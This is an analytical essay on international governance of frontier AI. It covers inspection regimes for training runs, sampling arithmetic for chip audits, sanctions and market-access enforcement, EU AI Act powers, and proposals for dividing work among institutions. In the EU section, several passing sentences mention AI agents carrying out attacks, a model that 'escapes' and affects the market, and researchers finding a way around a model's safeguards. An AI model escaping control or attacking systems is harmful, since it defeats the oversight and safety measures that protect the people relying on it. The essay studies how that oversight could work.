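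The nuclear test-ban treaty has never entered into force, but its organization runs a network of more than 300 stations that pick up shock waves, sound and radioactive particles. Its data centre in Vienna sends the readings to member states, which decide for themselves whether an event was a nuclear test. The network detected all six tests that North Korea announced. Training runs don't produce shock waves that can be detected from abroad, so members of an equivalent organization for AI would have to accept sensors inside their own data centres.

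### What an IAEA for AI would inspect

Several academics, companies and political leaders proposed an IAEA for AI in 2023. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives a more detailed version, in which the agency would set safety standards, monitor compliance and help countries share the benefits of AI.

Belfield proposes that the agency grow out of the AI safety institutes and summits. The institutes would first test models and agree on methods, and the summits would help turn these into common standards. The agency would then check whether companies had published what they promised, and try out remote monitoring that uses cryptography to protect their secrets. Auditors would enter data centres only in the last phase, mainly to check whether anyone had tampered with the chip features that make monitoring possible.

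Critics reply that governments disagree about the danger, that software is much harder to inspect than uranium, and that the IAEA has failed. Belfield expects tests of new models to settle some of the disagreement, and he considers the IAEA largely successful. On software, he argues that training needs huge, visible data centres and chips from very few suppliers. Many steps in the AI supply chain involve only one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each nuclear-related good under export controls. This is a good answer for training, but a finished model fits on a hard drive, and counting chips won't show where copies of it have gone.

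Belfield's agency would inspect companies and their data centres. Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an international body certify countries instead, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization audits national aviation authorities. The international body would examine each country's AI regulator, which would inspect the companies. The international body would need to see far fewer secrets, but it would be of little use against a government that was helping to hide a training run.

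In July 2026, Gabriel Accascina, a former UN development official, proposed starting smaller, with a standing UN unit that would evaluate models under voluntary agreements like those developers already have with Britain and the United States. He points out that the IAEA was operating by 1957, even though US-Soviet rivalry had made it seem impossible in 1953. His unit could give other countries some assurance about the models companies chose to submit, but it could not verify a limit on training unless it could also find models they withheld.

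### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is much stricter. Its purpose is to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.

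Within 120 days, each country would have to declare every facility housing a cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s (which cost about $500,000 in 2025) and open it to monitoring. Large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger site. Countries would submit a register of these chips, with serial numbers where available, update it at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors could use cameras, power and network measurements, and reruns of declared work. If these methods were not good enough, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

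Anyone planning a training run in the monitored range would have to hand over the training code and give supervised access to the data. American and Chinese inspectors would be on site, and both would have to approve the run in writing. They would also check that the code used only techniques on an approved list. The draft restricts research into more efficient training because it would make a fixed limit on operations less and less useful. Officials could verify compliance by interviewing researchers and placing auditors in high-risk organizations.

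This is reciprocal inspection inside a central body. A technical body would coordinate the work, but an Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, could veto its decisions. The council, which acts only by consensus, would also have to approve challenge inspections (visits to suspicious sites). Taken alone, that article would let either government block an inspection of its own territory, where the other would most want to look.

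The low threshold for clusters also means that inspectors would have to find very small sites. Scher and colleagues think that sites with 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect difficulty with sites below 100. They set the threshold at 16 because that many H100s would need about two years to reach the banned level of training. Inspectors would have to rely on sales records, police powers and whistleblowers to find such small clusters. These could work well against a private company, but much less well if the government were hiding the chips.

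### Checking 300 chips out of 10,000

Inspectors do not have to examine every chip at a site. Suppose an operator has registered 10,000 chips and has lied about 1% of them, for example by declaring that they serve users when they are really training a new model. A randomly chosen chip has a 99% chance of being one of the honestly declared ones. The probability that *n* random checks find at least one false declaration is therefore about

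1 − 0.99ⁿ.

Checking 300 chips gives inspectors about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 100 misdeclared chips. Those 100 chips would need 117 days to reach 10²⁴ operations, so inspectors who came every three months would probably catch the operator in time.

Now suppose three inspectorates each check a different 100 chips. Each has about a 63% chance of finding a false declaration. If they share their findings, the chance that all three learn of the violation is about 95%, the same as for a single inspectorate checking all 300 chips.

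If the three keep their results to themselves, each government has only its own 63% chance of learning about the violation. If a finding requires two of the three to discover a false declaration independently, the chance of reaching one falls to about 70%. If it requires all three, the chance is about 25%.

The inspectorates hardly need to coordinate which chips they check. If each independently draws its 100 chips at random, they will rarely pick the same chip, and their combined chance is still about 95%. But they do need to choose the chips themselves, because an operator who guides all three to the same 100 chips reduces their combined chance to at most 63%.

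These figures assume that inspectors always recognize a false declaration. If they miss half of them, 300 checks succeed only about 78% of the time, and about 600 are needed to restore the 95% rate. If their method can never detect a particular trick, more checks with the same method will not reveal it. In that case, three inspectorates with different methods would have an advantage over one.

Checks can also produce false alarms. If one check in 1,000 wrongly suggests a false declaration, 300 checks at an honest site have a 26% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Inspectorates that share every suspicion should therefore investigate further before they accuse anyone. A sample from a register, however large, cannot include chips that the operator left off the register.

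### One authority or several inspectorates

The sampling example shows that separate inspectorates can detect as much as a central authority if they share their results, so detection is not a reason to centralize. Three other arguments for a central authority are stronger.

One requirement is that everybody measures the same thing. Suppose a developer trains a model with 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations in an 8-bit format. An H100 performs these twice as fast as 16-bit operations, so one inspectorate might count each as half an operation, for a total of 0.75 × 10²⁴. The run would then be below the limit for that inspectorate and above it for one that counted every operation in full. The draft agreement uses whichever count is higher. A treaty can set such a rule without creating a single inspectorate, but somebody still has to settle the cases that the treaty did not foresee.

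A central authority also gives fewer people access to secrets. Suppose each inspectorate needs 20 people with access to a developer's models, and each person has a 1% chance of leaking something. The chance of at least one leak is 18% with one inspectorate and 45% with three. The risk per person could also be higher when inspectors work for a rival government, although a rival can plant spies in an international body too.

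Technology could make the number of inspectorates matter less. Baker and colleagues describe a secure computing cluster for inspections. The inspecting side supplies and guards the machines so that it can trust the results, while the inspected side controls everything that leaves the cluster so that little more than a verdict gets out. Several inspectorates could run their tests there without seeing the model. Nobody has yet shown that such a cluster would be secure against a capable state.

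The third argument is that a single finding from a central institution gives governments a common basis for action. When two rivals inspect each other, each may accuse the other, and other governments have to guess which is right. But a central institution's finding helps only if governments accept it. In March 2003, the head of the IAEA told the UN Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The United States, which claimed otherwise, invaded Iraq later that month, and no such programme was found.

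That episode supports both sides. The international inspectors were right and the American government was wrong, which is a reason to prefer an independent body. But the government with the power to act trusted its own assessment, and the United States and China would probably do the same if they suspected each other of a secret training run. Neither is likely to give up a lead in AI because an international official says the other has stopped. A rival's inspectors also have a strong motive to search hard, though they have a motive to exaggerate what they find.

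The most promising arrangement for the United States and China is probably to share the evidence and judge it separately. A common body would keep the chip register, maintain sensors that both sides had examined, and store the readings. American and Chinese inspectors would choose their own samples and report any suspicion to the common body. The two governments might reach different conclusions, but they would be working from the same data.

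Other countries would still need protection from a deal between the United States and China. Baker and colleagues suggest that a country with weak intelligence services could rely on each of them to expose the other's violations, since each would gain from it. This fails if both want to exceed the limit and quietly agree to ignore each other's training runs. Such a deal would be much harder to hide if analysts from other member countries could see the common body's evidence.

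## Who can enforce limits

If inspectors prove that a country has hidden a training run, their agency would usually report the breach and leave punishment to governments, because it has few penalties of its own. The IAEA, for example, can stop technical assistance to a member and suspend its rights in the agency. Only governments can freeze a country's assets, stop selling it chips or close their markets to its companies.

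A penalty deters a government if its cost, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeds the gain from the breach. Suppose a secret training run is worth $10 billion to a government, inspectors have a 50% chance of detecting it, and the penalty is $30 billion. If the penalty always follows detection, its expected cost is $15 billion and the government is better off complying. If other governments impose it after only one in five detections, the expected cost falls to $3 billion, and even perfect detection would raise it only to $6 billion, still less than the run is worth.

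### Two referrals of Iran

The IAEA's Board has reported Iran to the UN Security Council twice, 20 years apart. The Board found Iran in breach of its nuclear safeguards obligations in September 2005, then twice delayed the referral to leave time for diplomacy, according to Iran Watch's *U.S. Statement to the IAEA Board of Governors on Iran Resolution* (2006). The Board voted for the referral in February 2006, and Iran Watch's *IAEA* (2006) lists China and Russia among those in favour. The Council told Iran to halt some of its nuclear work. When Iran refused, the Council imposed several rounds of sanctions, starting in December 2006.

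Governments suspended those sanctions under a 2015 deal, which negotiators designed so that a veto could not block the sanctions' return. If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025. Russia and China say the three countries had no right to use it and that the sanctions have ended, according to The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026).

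The second referral came in September 2026. The Times of Israel's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council for nuclear ‘non-compliance’* dates the finding of non-compliance to June 2025, 15 months earlier.

| | 2006 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Board vote (for, against, abstaining) | 27–3–5 | 23–3–8 |
| China and Russia | For | Against |
| Time from finding to referral | 4 months | 15 months |
| What followed | First sanctions within 11 months | Veto of the sanctions monitors within 8 days |

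Russia and China vetoed a new mandate for the experts who tracked breaches of the sanctions on Iran, although 11 of the Security Council's 15 members voted to renew it (Anadolu Agency, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*). They could not stop the Council from discussing the IAEA's referral of Iran, because procedural votes cannot be vetoed. The Council met on 27 October, according to the Iranian newspaper Kayhan. But it is unlikely to take any action, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The United States now wants a monitoring panel outside the Council.

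The two cases also differ because Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran says the attacks have made safe inspection there impossible. Governments therefore disagree about who is to blame for the missing inspections, as well as about the punishment.

Iran has no veto in the UN Security Council, so it needed a permanent member to block sanctions for it. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, can each block sanctions themselves. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes, but not from votes on sanctions. The Council could therefore punish a smaller country that hosted a dangerous AI project, if no permanent member protected it, but it could not punish the United States or China, which are the most likely to host one. An automatic penalty like the one in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal could take effect without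 a vote, but it would not make a permanent member apply a penalty that it considered illegal.

### Punishment by separate governments

Governments can also impose penalties without the Council, as the Montreal Protocol's members did when they restricted trade with outsiders, but each government would prefer the others to bear the cost. Suppose ten countries consider excluding a lax country's AI products, which would cost each participant $2 billion. If at least seven take part, the lax country gives in and each of the ten gains $5 billion from greater safety.

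A country that expects exactly six others to act gains $3 billion by joining them. If it expects fewer, it would lose $2 billion by acting. If it expects seven or more, it can stay out and keep the full $5 billion. The outcome is therefore stable if either no country acts or exactly seven do. A public finding by a trusted body doesn't determine which three countries stay out, but it makes action by seven more likely, because every country learns of the breach at the same time and knows that the others have too.

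A ruling against a powerful country does not give a weaker one the means to enforce it. In the WTO, a panel rules on the breach and the injured country may then retaliate. Antigua and Barbuda won a case against American restrictions on online gambling, and in 2007 arbitrators valued its right to retaliate at $21 million a year. Taxing American imports would mostly have hurt Antiguans, so the arbitrators let Antigua suspend American intellectual property rights instead, but years later it still had not done so.

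### Public lists and the banks that act on them

The Financial Action Task Force, which combats money laundering, relies on banks to impose most of the penalties on countries that fall short. Officials from other countries compare a country's laws with the organization's 40 recommendations, then visit to judge whether the laws work. A country with poor results usually gets at least a year to improve. If it doesn't improve enough, it agrees to an action plan and goes on a public "grey list". For the few countries on the "black list", such as North Korea and Iran, the organization asks governments to take countermeasures. Banks check customers from listed countries more closely, and sometimes drop them because the checks cost more than the business is worth.

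In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated that grey-listing reduces the capital flowing into a country by 7.6% of its GDP on average. They tried to adjust for other influences, but some of that drop may reflect investors avoiding the weak institutions that get a country listed. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), Julia Morse found that listed countries adopted laws against terrorist financing faster than others.

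New laws do not necessarily reduce crime. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and emailed thousands of firms that set up companies. In nearly half of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification. Firms in tax havens, which had long been under pressure from international blacklists, followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States.

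That result supports the main complaint about fairness. In 2016 the organization gave the United States the lowest possible rating for its rules on revealing who owns a company, but never put it on a list. Poor countries are listed far more often, and much of the harm falls on their citizens, for example when a bank closes the account of a firm that migrants use to send money home. The organization has since changed its criteria to focus more on rich countries and large financial sectors. A target can still escape the pressure by passing laws that it barely enforces, or by being too important for banks to drop.

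An AI version would need companies to do what the banks do. Cloud providers could refuse large computing jobs from listed countries, and insurers could charge more to cover developers in those countries. This might work well against a small country that wanted to attract reckless developers, but it would work badly against the United States, since American companies provide much of the world's cloud computing.

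### Certifying countries and withholding chips

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes certifying each country's AI regulation and enforcing the standards through trade penalties. Certified countries would refuse goods from uncertified ones if the supply chain involved AI from an uncertified country. They would also refuse to export specialized chips and other AI inputs to uncertified countries. Each country would write these bans into its own law, so no vote in the Security Council could block them.

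The United States already does something similar in aviation, where its Federal Aviation Administration judges whether other countries' regulators meet international standards. When it downgraded Mexico in May 2021, Mexican airlines could keep their existing American routes but not add new ones. Mexico changed its law and regained the top rating in September 2023. The pressure worked, but it came from one country with a large market, not from the International Civil Aviation Organization. Mexico could not have put the same pressure on the United States.

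Trager and colleagues' scheme would impose costs on importers and their customers as well as on exporters in uncertified countries. A target could evade the scheme by hiding where its AI came from. Customs officers can check a plane's registration, but they can't tell by looking at a car whether its designers used an uncertified model. A government could also pass the certifier's review and then ignore violations by a favoured company.

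Governments can stop chips at a border more easily than software, and they can also offer access to chips as a reward. The Emirati company G42 removed equipment from China's Huawei while seeking American technology, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. Withholding chips is a slow punishment because a country that loses its supply keeps the chips it has. With 10,000 H100s, it could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations within a year, even at 40% of the chips' top speed. If its rivals' computing power doubles annually, a country that started level with them would have half as much as they do after one year and a quarter after two.

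The target can also smuggle chips, rent them abroad or make its own. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024. The seller loses money as well. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion in early 2025 after the United States restricted a chip the company had designed for China. That December, Donald Trump said Nvidia could sell a more powerful chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. That income would give the government a reason not to block sales as a sanction.

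### Access to markets

Countries that make neither frontier models nor chips can still refuse to buy them. On 23 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron told a UN summit in Barbados that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris call for AI safety before they gain access to markets, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). By then, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call.

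Signing a statement of principles requires little of a company. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits governments, researchers and developers to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the companies also promised shutdown mechanisms, but that the French safety group CeSIA said the call lacked enforcement power. A condition for market access that required only agreement with principles would probably exclude very few developers.

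PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarizes a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and EU members make access to their combined markets conditional on pre-deployment testing and independent audits.

Countries have more leverage when they combine their markets, because a company may prefer leaving a single market to complying with its conditions. Suppose the conditions cost a developer $3 billion a year, and before that cost it earns an annual profit of $2 billion in the EU and $4 billion in the other countries combined. If the EU acts alone, the developer saves $1 billion a year by leaving. If all of them act, leaving costs it $3 billion a year more than complying. The developer's best way to avoid the conditions is then to split the coalition, for instance by offering one member early access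 or a new data centre. The US government could also threaten tariffs.

If the developer leaves, hospitals and businesses in the coalition lose its model. Small countries have the most to lose relative to their leverage. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants buyers to have the right to cut off a model in an emergency. Using that right could protect Barbados from a malfunctioning system, but the lost sales would barely affect the developer.

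### The EU's powers since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the legal power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict access to them and fine their developers, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* distinguishes two sets:

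- Some developers of the most advanced models had to answer questions about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release.
- More than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data had to supply them and explain how they complied with copyright law.

The recipients of the requests included Chinese companies, according to Arab48. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, later confirmed that the AI Office had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about attacks by their agents, as Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports. The AI Office can send a request without having found a breach. If the answers are inadequate, it can evaluate the model itself, and it can fine a company for misleading answers. No fine appears to have followed by early December.

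The requests also raise the question of whether the law covers models in testing. A Commission official told reporters that the law does not apply during tests but does once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the attack on Hugging Face. Some lawyers think it covers only models on the market. Even if the Commission is right, it could act only after an escape.

A fine may also be too small to deter a company. For a company with annual revenue of $40 billion, the maximum fine is $1.2 billion. If the company sees a one in four chance of paying it, the expected cost is $300 million, so a release that earns an extra $500 million would still be worthwhile. Losing access to the EU market would be a much stronger threat if the company earned a fifth of its revenue there, but it would also hurt European users. The company could also choose to leave the EU, and the Commission could not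 recall copies of any weights it had already published.

### The American order of June 2026

The fastest enforcement so far came from the developer's home government. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone the same day. The IAEA's Board, by comparison, took four months to go from a finding on Iran to its first referral.

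The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that other public models could find the same software flaws. The company had an interest in playing down the problem, but the order gave no details of the concern, so outsiders could not tell who was right.

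The legal basis was also doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department had never treated access to a model as an export. In three earlier opinions, the department had said that using cloud software remotely was not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to let the department regulate such use. The Next Web (2026) reports that a legal technology company with staff in Canada, which used Fable 5, sued on 23 June. The government lifted the restrictions a week later.

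The department lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 through a deal with Anthropic. According to DW, the company agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for its future models, while the department kept the right to reimpose the restrictions. The government thus gained influence over future models without a new law or court ruling. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) describes the resulting regulation as ad hoc.

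The order heavily affected foreign users, who had no say in it. KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026) reports that Macron welcomed American officials' recognition of the danger but criticized the order as "strictly nationalist". He also promised more money for French AI companies. Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reports that leaders at the same G7 summit discussed giving "trusted partners" access to American models. If a government switches off models often, its allies will look for other suppliers, and its future orders will affect fewer of the world's users.

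The order worked because Anthropic ran the models on computers it could control and obeyed its own government. A similar order would do little to stop people from using a model whose weights were already public. Such orders also depend on a government that wants to stop the model.

### Which breaches need a central finding

A finding by a central institution is most useful when the evidence is secret or disputed and several governments must act together, as with a hidden training run. If Japan has to give up chip sales because American intelligence accuses a third country of hiding one, it will want someone other than the United States to examine the evidence. Certification also needs a single assessor, because governments that rate each other separately may favour their allies.

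Governments that coordinate can enforce a testing rule at the point of sale without such a finding, because each can require the same certificate and block the sale of any model that lacks it. They need to agree on the test, share the results and resist separate deals with developers. A government can stop a company on its own territory without coordination, as the United States did in June, but people affected abroad would be better protected if an outside body could review the order afterwards.

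Neither a central body nor a group of smaller countries can force the United States or China to end a training run that its own government wants. Both powers have Security Council vetoes, large home markets and large stocks of chips. They also have nuclear weapons, so bombing their data centres, as Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, would risk nuclear war. Other countries can penalize a breach by closing their markets or withholding manufacturing equipment, but a power that expects a decisive advantage from the run may accept the penalty. The main remaining deterrent is that the other power would drop its own limits too, which works only if both would rather keep the limits than race without them.

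## Proposals to divide the work among specialised institutions

Governments may want a single trusted body to decide whether a country has hidden a training run, but they can learn more about testing if several institutes try different methods. Many proposals therefore fall between a central authority over frontier AI and today's patchwork of institutions, centralizing some functions and leaving others dispersed.

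Anyone designing such a system has to decide whether to give different functions to different bodies, and then whether to give each function to one body or several. A system with one scientific panel, one standards body and one inspectorate would separate the functions but have only one body for each. Unlike the UN's separate bodies for ships and aircraft, these three would all deal with the same models. Scientists who found a danger would have to pass the case to officials who could set limits, and those officials would have to pass it to inspectors.

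### Seven kinds of institution

*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews 49 proposals for new AI bodies and sorts them into seven models.

| Model | Main job | Existing example |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | Tell governments what experts know | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) |
| Political consensus-building | Help governments agree on a response | G7 |
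| Coordination of policy | Align national rules and help countries apply them | International Civil Aviation Organization |
| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | Stop dangerous uses or the spread of a technology | IAEA |
| Stabilization and emergency response | Give early warning and coordinate the reaction | Financial Stability Board |
| Joint research | Pool money and talent for a shared project | CERN |
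| Distribution of benefits | Give poorer countries access | Gavi, which funds vaccines |

Existing institutions often combine several of these functions. The IAEA, for example, both promotes nuclear energy and inspects nuclear facilities. Maas and Villalobos suggest studying which functions fit together, such as regulating and verifying compliance. They also found most of the proposals vague about the features an institution would need to work.

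The comparisons with the IPCC and the IAEA also have weaknesses. Critics cited in the review point out that almost two decades of international scientific assessments preceded the IPCC, and that climate scientists have rich data while researchers studying digital technology often cannot get data from companies. The IAEA took four years to adopt its first safeguards document and 40 to approve the Additional Protocol, a pace that would probably be too slow for an AI inspectorate.

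Relatively few proposals address emergency response. One would create a technology stability board, and another would let an international body issue alerts about dangerous AI systems, similar to Interpol's "red notices" for wanted people.

### How four plans share out the work

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind and ten co-authors group eight functions into four institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would assess opportunities and risks. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries apply them, and perhaps monitor compliance and control inputs such as chips. A Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or build advanced models and widen access to them. An AI Safety Project would be a joint laboratory for safety research.

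This plan still gives four of the eight functions to one body, the Governance Organization. It would write the rules and might also check whether countries followed them. Ho and colleagues worry that the organization would set standards too slowly, and suggest that it work with faster expert bodies or let a small group of frontier states deal with urgent risks first.

They also see difficulties with the other three. The Commission would have little research on advanced AI to summarize, whereas the latest IPCC assessment drew on 14,000 scientific papers. The Collaborative could use its models to repair flaws in critical infrastructure, but a model good enough to do that could also help an attacker, so sharing it widely would be risky. The Safety Project might draw researchers away from the companies whose systems they are trying to make safe, though joint appointments could reduce that problem.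 Companies might also refuse to hand over their models, but some of the research only needs to query a model, and some can use older ones.

Ho and colleagues do not claim that their grouping is the best. The Commission could merge with the Safety Project, for example, so that one institution both did research and summarized it.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a looser arrangement. It has four functions: building scientific understanding, setting standards, sharing benefits and promoting collective security. Several institutions would probably contribute to each, with different members. The paper offers three reasons for this:

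- AI governance has to make progress on several fronts at once;
- some tasks need every country, while others work only in a small group;
- governments can start with non-binding agreements instead of waiting for treaties.

The first reason is weak, since one organization can work on several tasks at once through separate departments. The second is stronger, because a government that would never join an inspectorate might still send scientists to an expert panel, and that choice is easier to offer if the two bodies are separate.

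The Carnegie Endowment also names two familiar drawbacks, poor coordination and forum shopping. It cites cyberspace as a warning, because disagreement among the major powers has left its governance extremely fragmented.

The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence made seven recommendations in September 2024: a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, a standards exchange, a network for building skills, a global fund, a data framework and an AI office in the UN Secretariat. They do not include an inspectorate. The UN (2024) presented the seven together as a "globally inclusive and distributed architecture".

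The advisory body considered an international AI agency but did not propose one at that time. It reasoned that states might need an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. Waiting avoids building an agency for dangers that never appear, but governments would have to recognize the change in risk early enough to negotiate an agency before they needed it. A scientific panel could help them recognize that change but would have no power to make them negotiate.

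Belfield divides the work among institutions that depend on one another. National regulators would require companies to report large training runs, and might later require approval for them. His International AI Agency would align the national rules and monitor compliance. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that complied with the agency's standards. This condition copies the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to countries without IAEA safeguards. The chip restriction would cover fewer than one in 400,000 of the world's chips.

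The fourth part is a project led by the United States, in which allied governments and companies would jointly train frontier models. Belfield compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the cost but the United States has first access, and which he notes is notorious for delays and overspending. The project would begin with a pilot. If that went well, it could get the newest chips first and gradually absorb private efforts, which might reduce the number of leading projects from about four to one.

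The links give countries a strong reason to take part, because a country that left the agency could lose its chip supply. They also let a failure spread, since a country that the agency wrongly certified would get chips it should not have. The United States would be the main decision-maker in the project and probably the most powerful member of the agency overseeing it, so the inspectors might hesitate to criticize the project. Belfield expects China to stay outside both the project and the agency. He concedes that the plan would be much less attractive if developers learned to build frontier models without huge amounts of computing power.

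The table compares the four plans by function.

| Function | Ho and colleagues | Carnegie Endowment | UN advisory body | Belfield | Agreement on one body? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Commission on Frontier AI | An authoritative platform, alongside other arrangements | Scientific panel | Summit reports, with the UN taking over part of the work | Nearly |
| Standards | Governance Organization | Several forums | Exchange among standard-setters | International AI Agency | No |
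| Inspection | Governance Organization, if needed | Part of collective security; several arrangements | None proposed | International AI Agency | Only between Ho and Belfield |
| Emergency response | No separate body | Part of collective security; several arrangements | No separate body | No separate body | No |
| Joint research | AI Safety Project | Not a separate function | No joint laboratory | US-led allied project | No; the two projects have different aims |
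| Sharing of benefits | Frontier AI Collaborative | Several arrangements | Skills network, fund and data framework | International AI Agency | No |

The plans come closest to agreeing on a single scientific assessment, which is relatively easy to accept because it does not oblige governments to do anything. The two plans that assign inspection to a named institution each give it to a single body. The plans provide the least institutional detail on emergency response, although a dangerous test result would require such a response.

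### A model crosses a threshold

Suppose governments have agreed on a capability threshold for biological weapons. A model crosses it if amateurs who use the model are at least three times as likely as other amateurs to complete a harmless substitute for the dangerous laboratory work. A company in country A lets country B's AI safety institute test an unreleased model. In the test, 16 of 40 amateurs with the model succeed, compared with 4 of 40 without it. The model has made success four times as likely, so it crosses the threshold.

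The network of AI safety institutes is better suited than a scientific panel to confirming the result, because its members run tests themselves. Suppose a second institute repeats the trial, and this time 10 of 40 succeed with the model and 4 of 40 without it. The model now makes success only 2.5 times as likely, which is below the threshold, but the difference between the two trials could well be chance. If the institutes combine their data, 26 of 80 succeed with the model and 8 of 80 without it. That ratio of 3.25 is above the threshold, but somebody needs the authority to combine the trials.

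Both information and authority can be lost in this first handover. Country B's institute may have promised the company that it would keep the details secret, so the second institute may be unable to repeat the trial exactly. The company may also refuse to give the second institute access. If the company volunteered the model for B's tests, it can stop cooperating.

The UN, Country A or the host of the next AI summit could convene governments, but each may expect one of the others to act. A scientific panel that follows the IPCC's practice would not tell governments what to do, so it might confirm the danger without calling for a meeting. The summit series had no permanent secretariat when Belfield wrote, and he proposed one to follow up on promises between meetings.

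The second handover, from scientists to governments, can also distort the result. The institutes know that the ratio is about 3.25 and that another trial might put it below 3, but a minister may hear that the model can make biological weapons, or that the scientists disagree.

**Who sets the conditions?** Governments may agree that the model needs strong safeguards and ask a standards body to work out the details. That body might propose that the company keep the weights secret, offer help with advanced biology only to vetted users, and protect its computers against foreign spies. Authority is most likely to be lost at this third handover, because only country A can compel the company to accept the conditions. If A stayed away from the meeting or disagreed with the result, the conditions are only advice.

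A's regulator or an international inspectorate could check compliance. Inspectors can easily check whether the company vets its users, but they would find it harder to tell whether a foreign spy could steal the weights. They also need a legal right to enter the company's buildings. Even with that right, the fourth handover can fail, for example if the inspectors receive a list of conditions but not the test results behind them. The company could then release a smaller model that was trained on the first one's answers and gives the same dangerous help, and the inspectors may still report that the company has met every condition on the first model.

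The institutions also have to pass a case back to those that handled it earlier. If inspectors find a breach, governments need to know. If the company removes the dangerous ability, the institutes have to test the model again and somebody has to lift the conditions.

If each of the four handovers works 90% of the time and they fail independently, the whole chain works only about 66% of the time.

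### Would a single body do better?

The case shows why people might want one organization to handle everything. Its testers, lawyers and inspectors could use the same files, and its director would be responsible for the outcome. In the divided system, every institution might do its job properly and the company might still release the model before the conditions were ready, without anyone breaking a rule or being responsible for the release.

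Putting AI testers and decision-makers in the same organization does not ensure that the decision-makers act on what the testers find, because a large organization still has handovers between its departments. The World Health Organization, for example, announced an Ebola outbreak in Guinea in March 2014 but did not declare an international emergency until 8 August, although it had the authority to do so throughout that time.

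Separation also gives scientists some protection from pressure. A company has less to gain by pressing institutes that only report how much a model helps amateurs than institutes that can also block its release. Separation may also help rivals cooperate. Maas and Villalobos cite a study in which American and Chinese experts readily worked together on technical AI standards, although their governments were much less willing to agree on ethical ones.

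How well the scientists are protected depends on how their findings are handed over to governments. At the IPCC, government representatives and scientists go through the summary of each report line by line, but any change must be consistent with the underlying scientific report, so governments can't rewrite the findings. This line-by-line review would be too slow for an AI model that a company wants to release the following week.

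Specialised institutions can hire experts in one field, but this is a weaker argument for dividing the work, since a single institution can have specialised departments.

A better argument for separation is that one failure does less damage. In January 2025 the United States gave notice that it would leave the World Health Organization, which tracks diseases, sets health standards and responds to emergencies all in one body. With separate AI institutions, a government angry about an inspection could leave the inspectorate but stay on the scientific panel. This limits the damage only if the remaining institutions can function without the one it left. In Belfield's plan, losing the inspectorate would also leave the chip agreement without a trusted way to decide who could buy chips.

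Rivalry makes the handovers worse. An institution that depends on government funding may withhold a striking result until it can announce it publicly. A country that dislikes the first test result can ask a friendlier institute for another test and call its own meeting. Two groups of countries might then set different conditions for the same model. One central body would make this harder, but countries outside it could still do the same.

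### A lead body, a shared register and common thresholds

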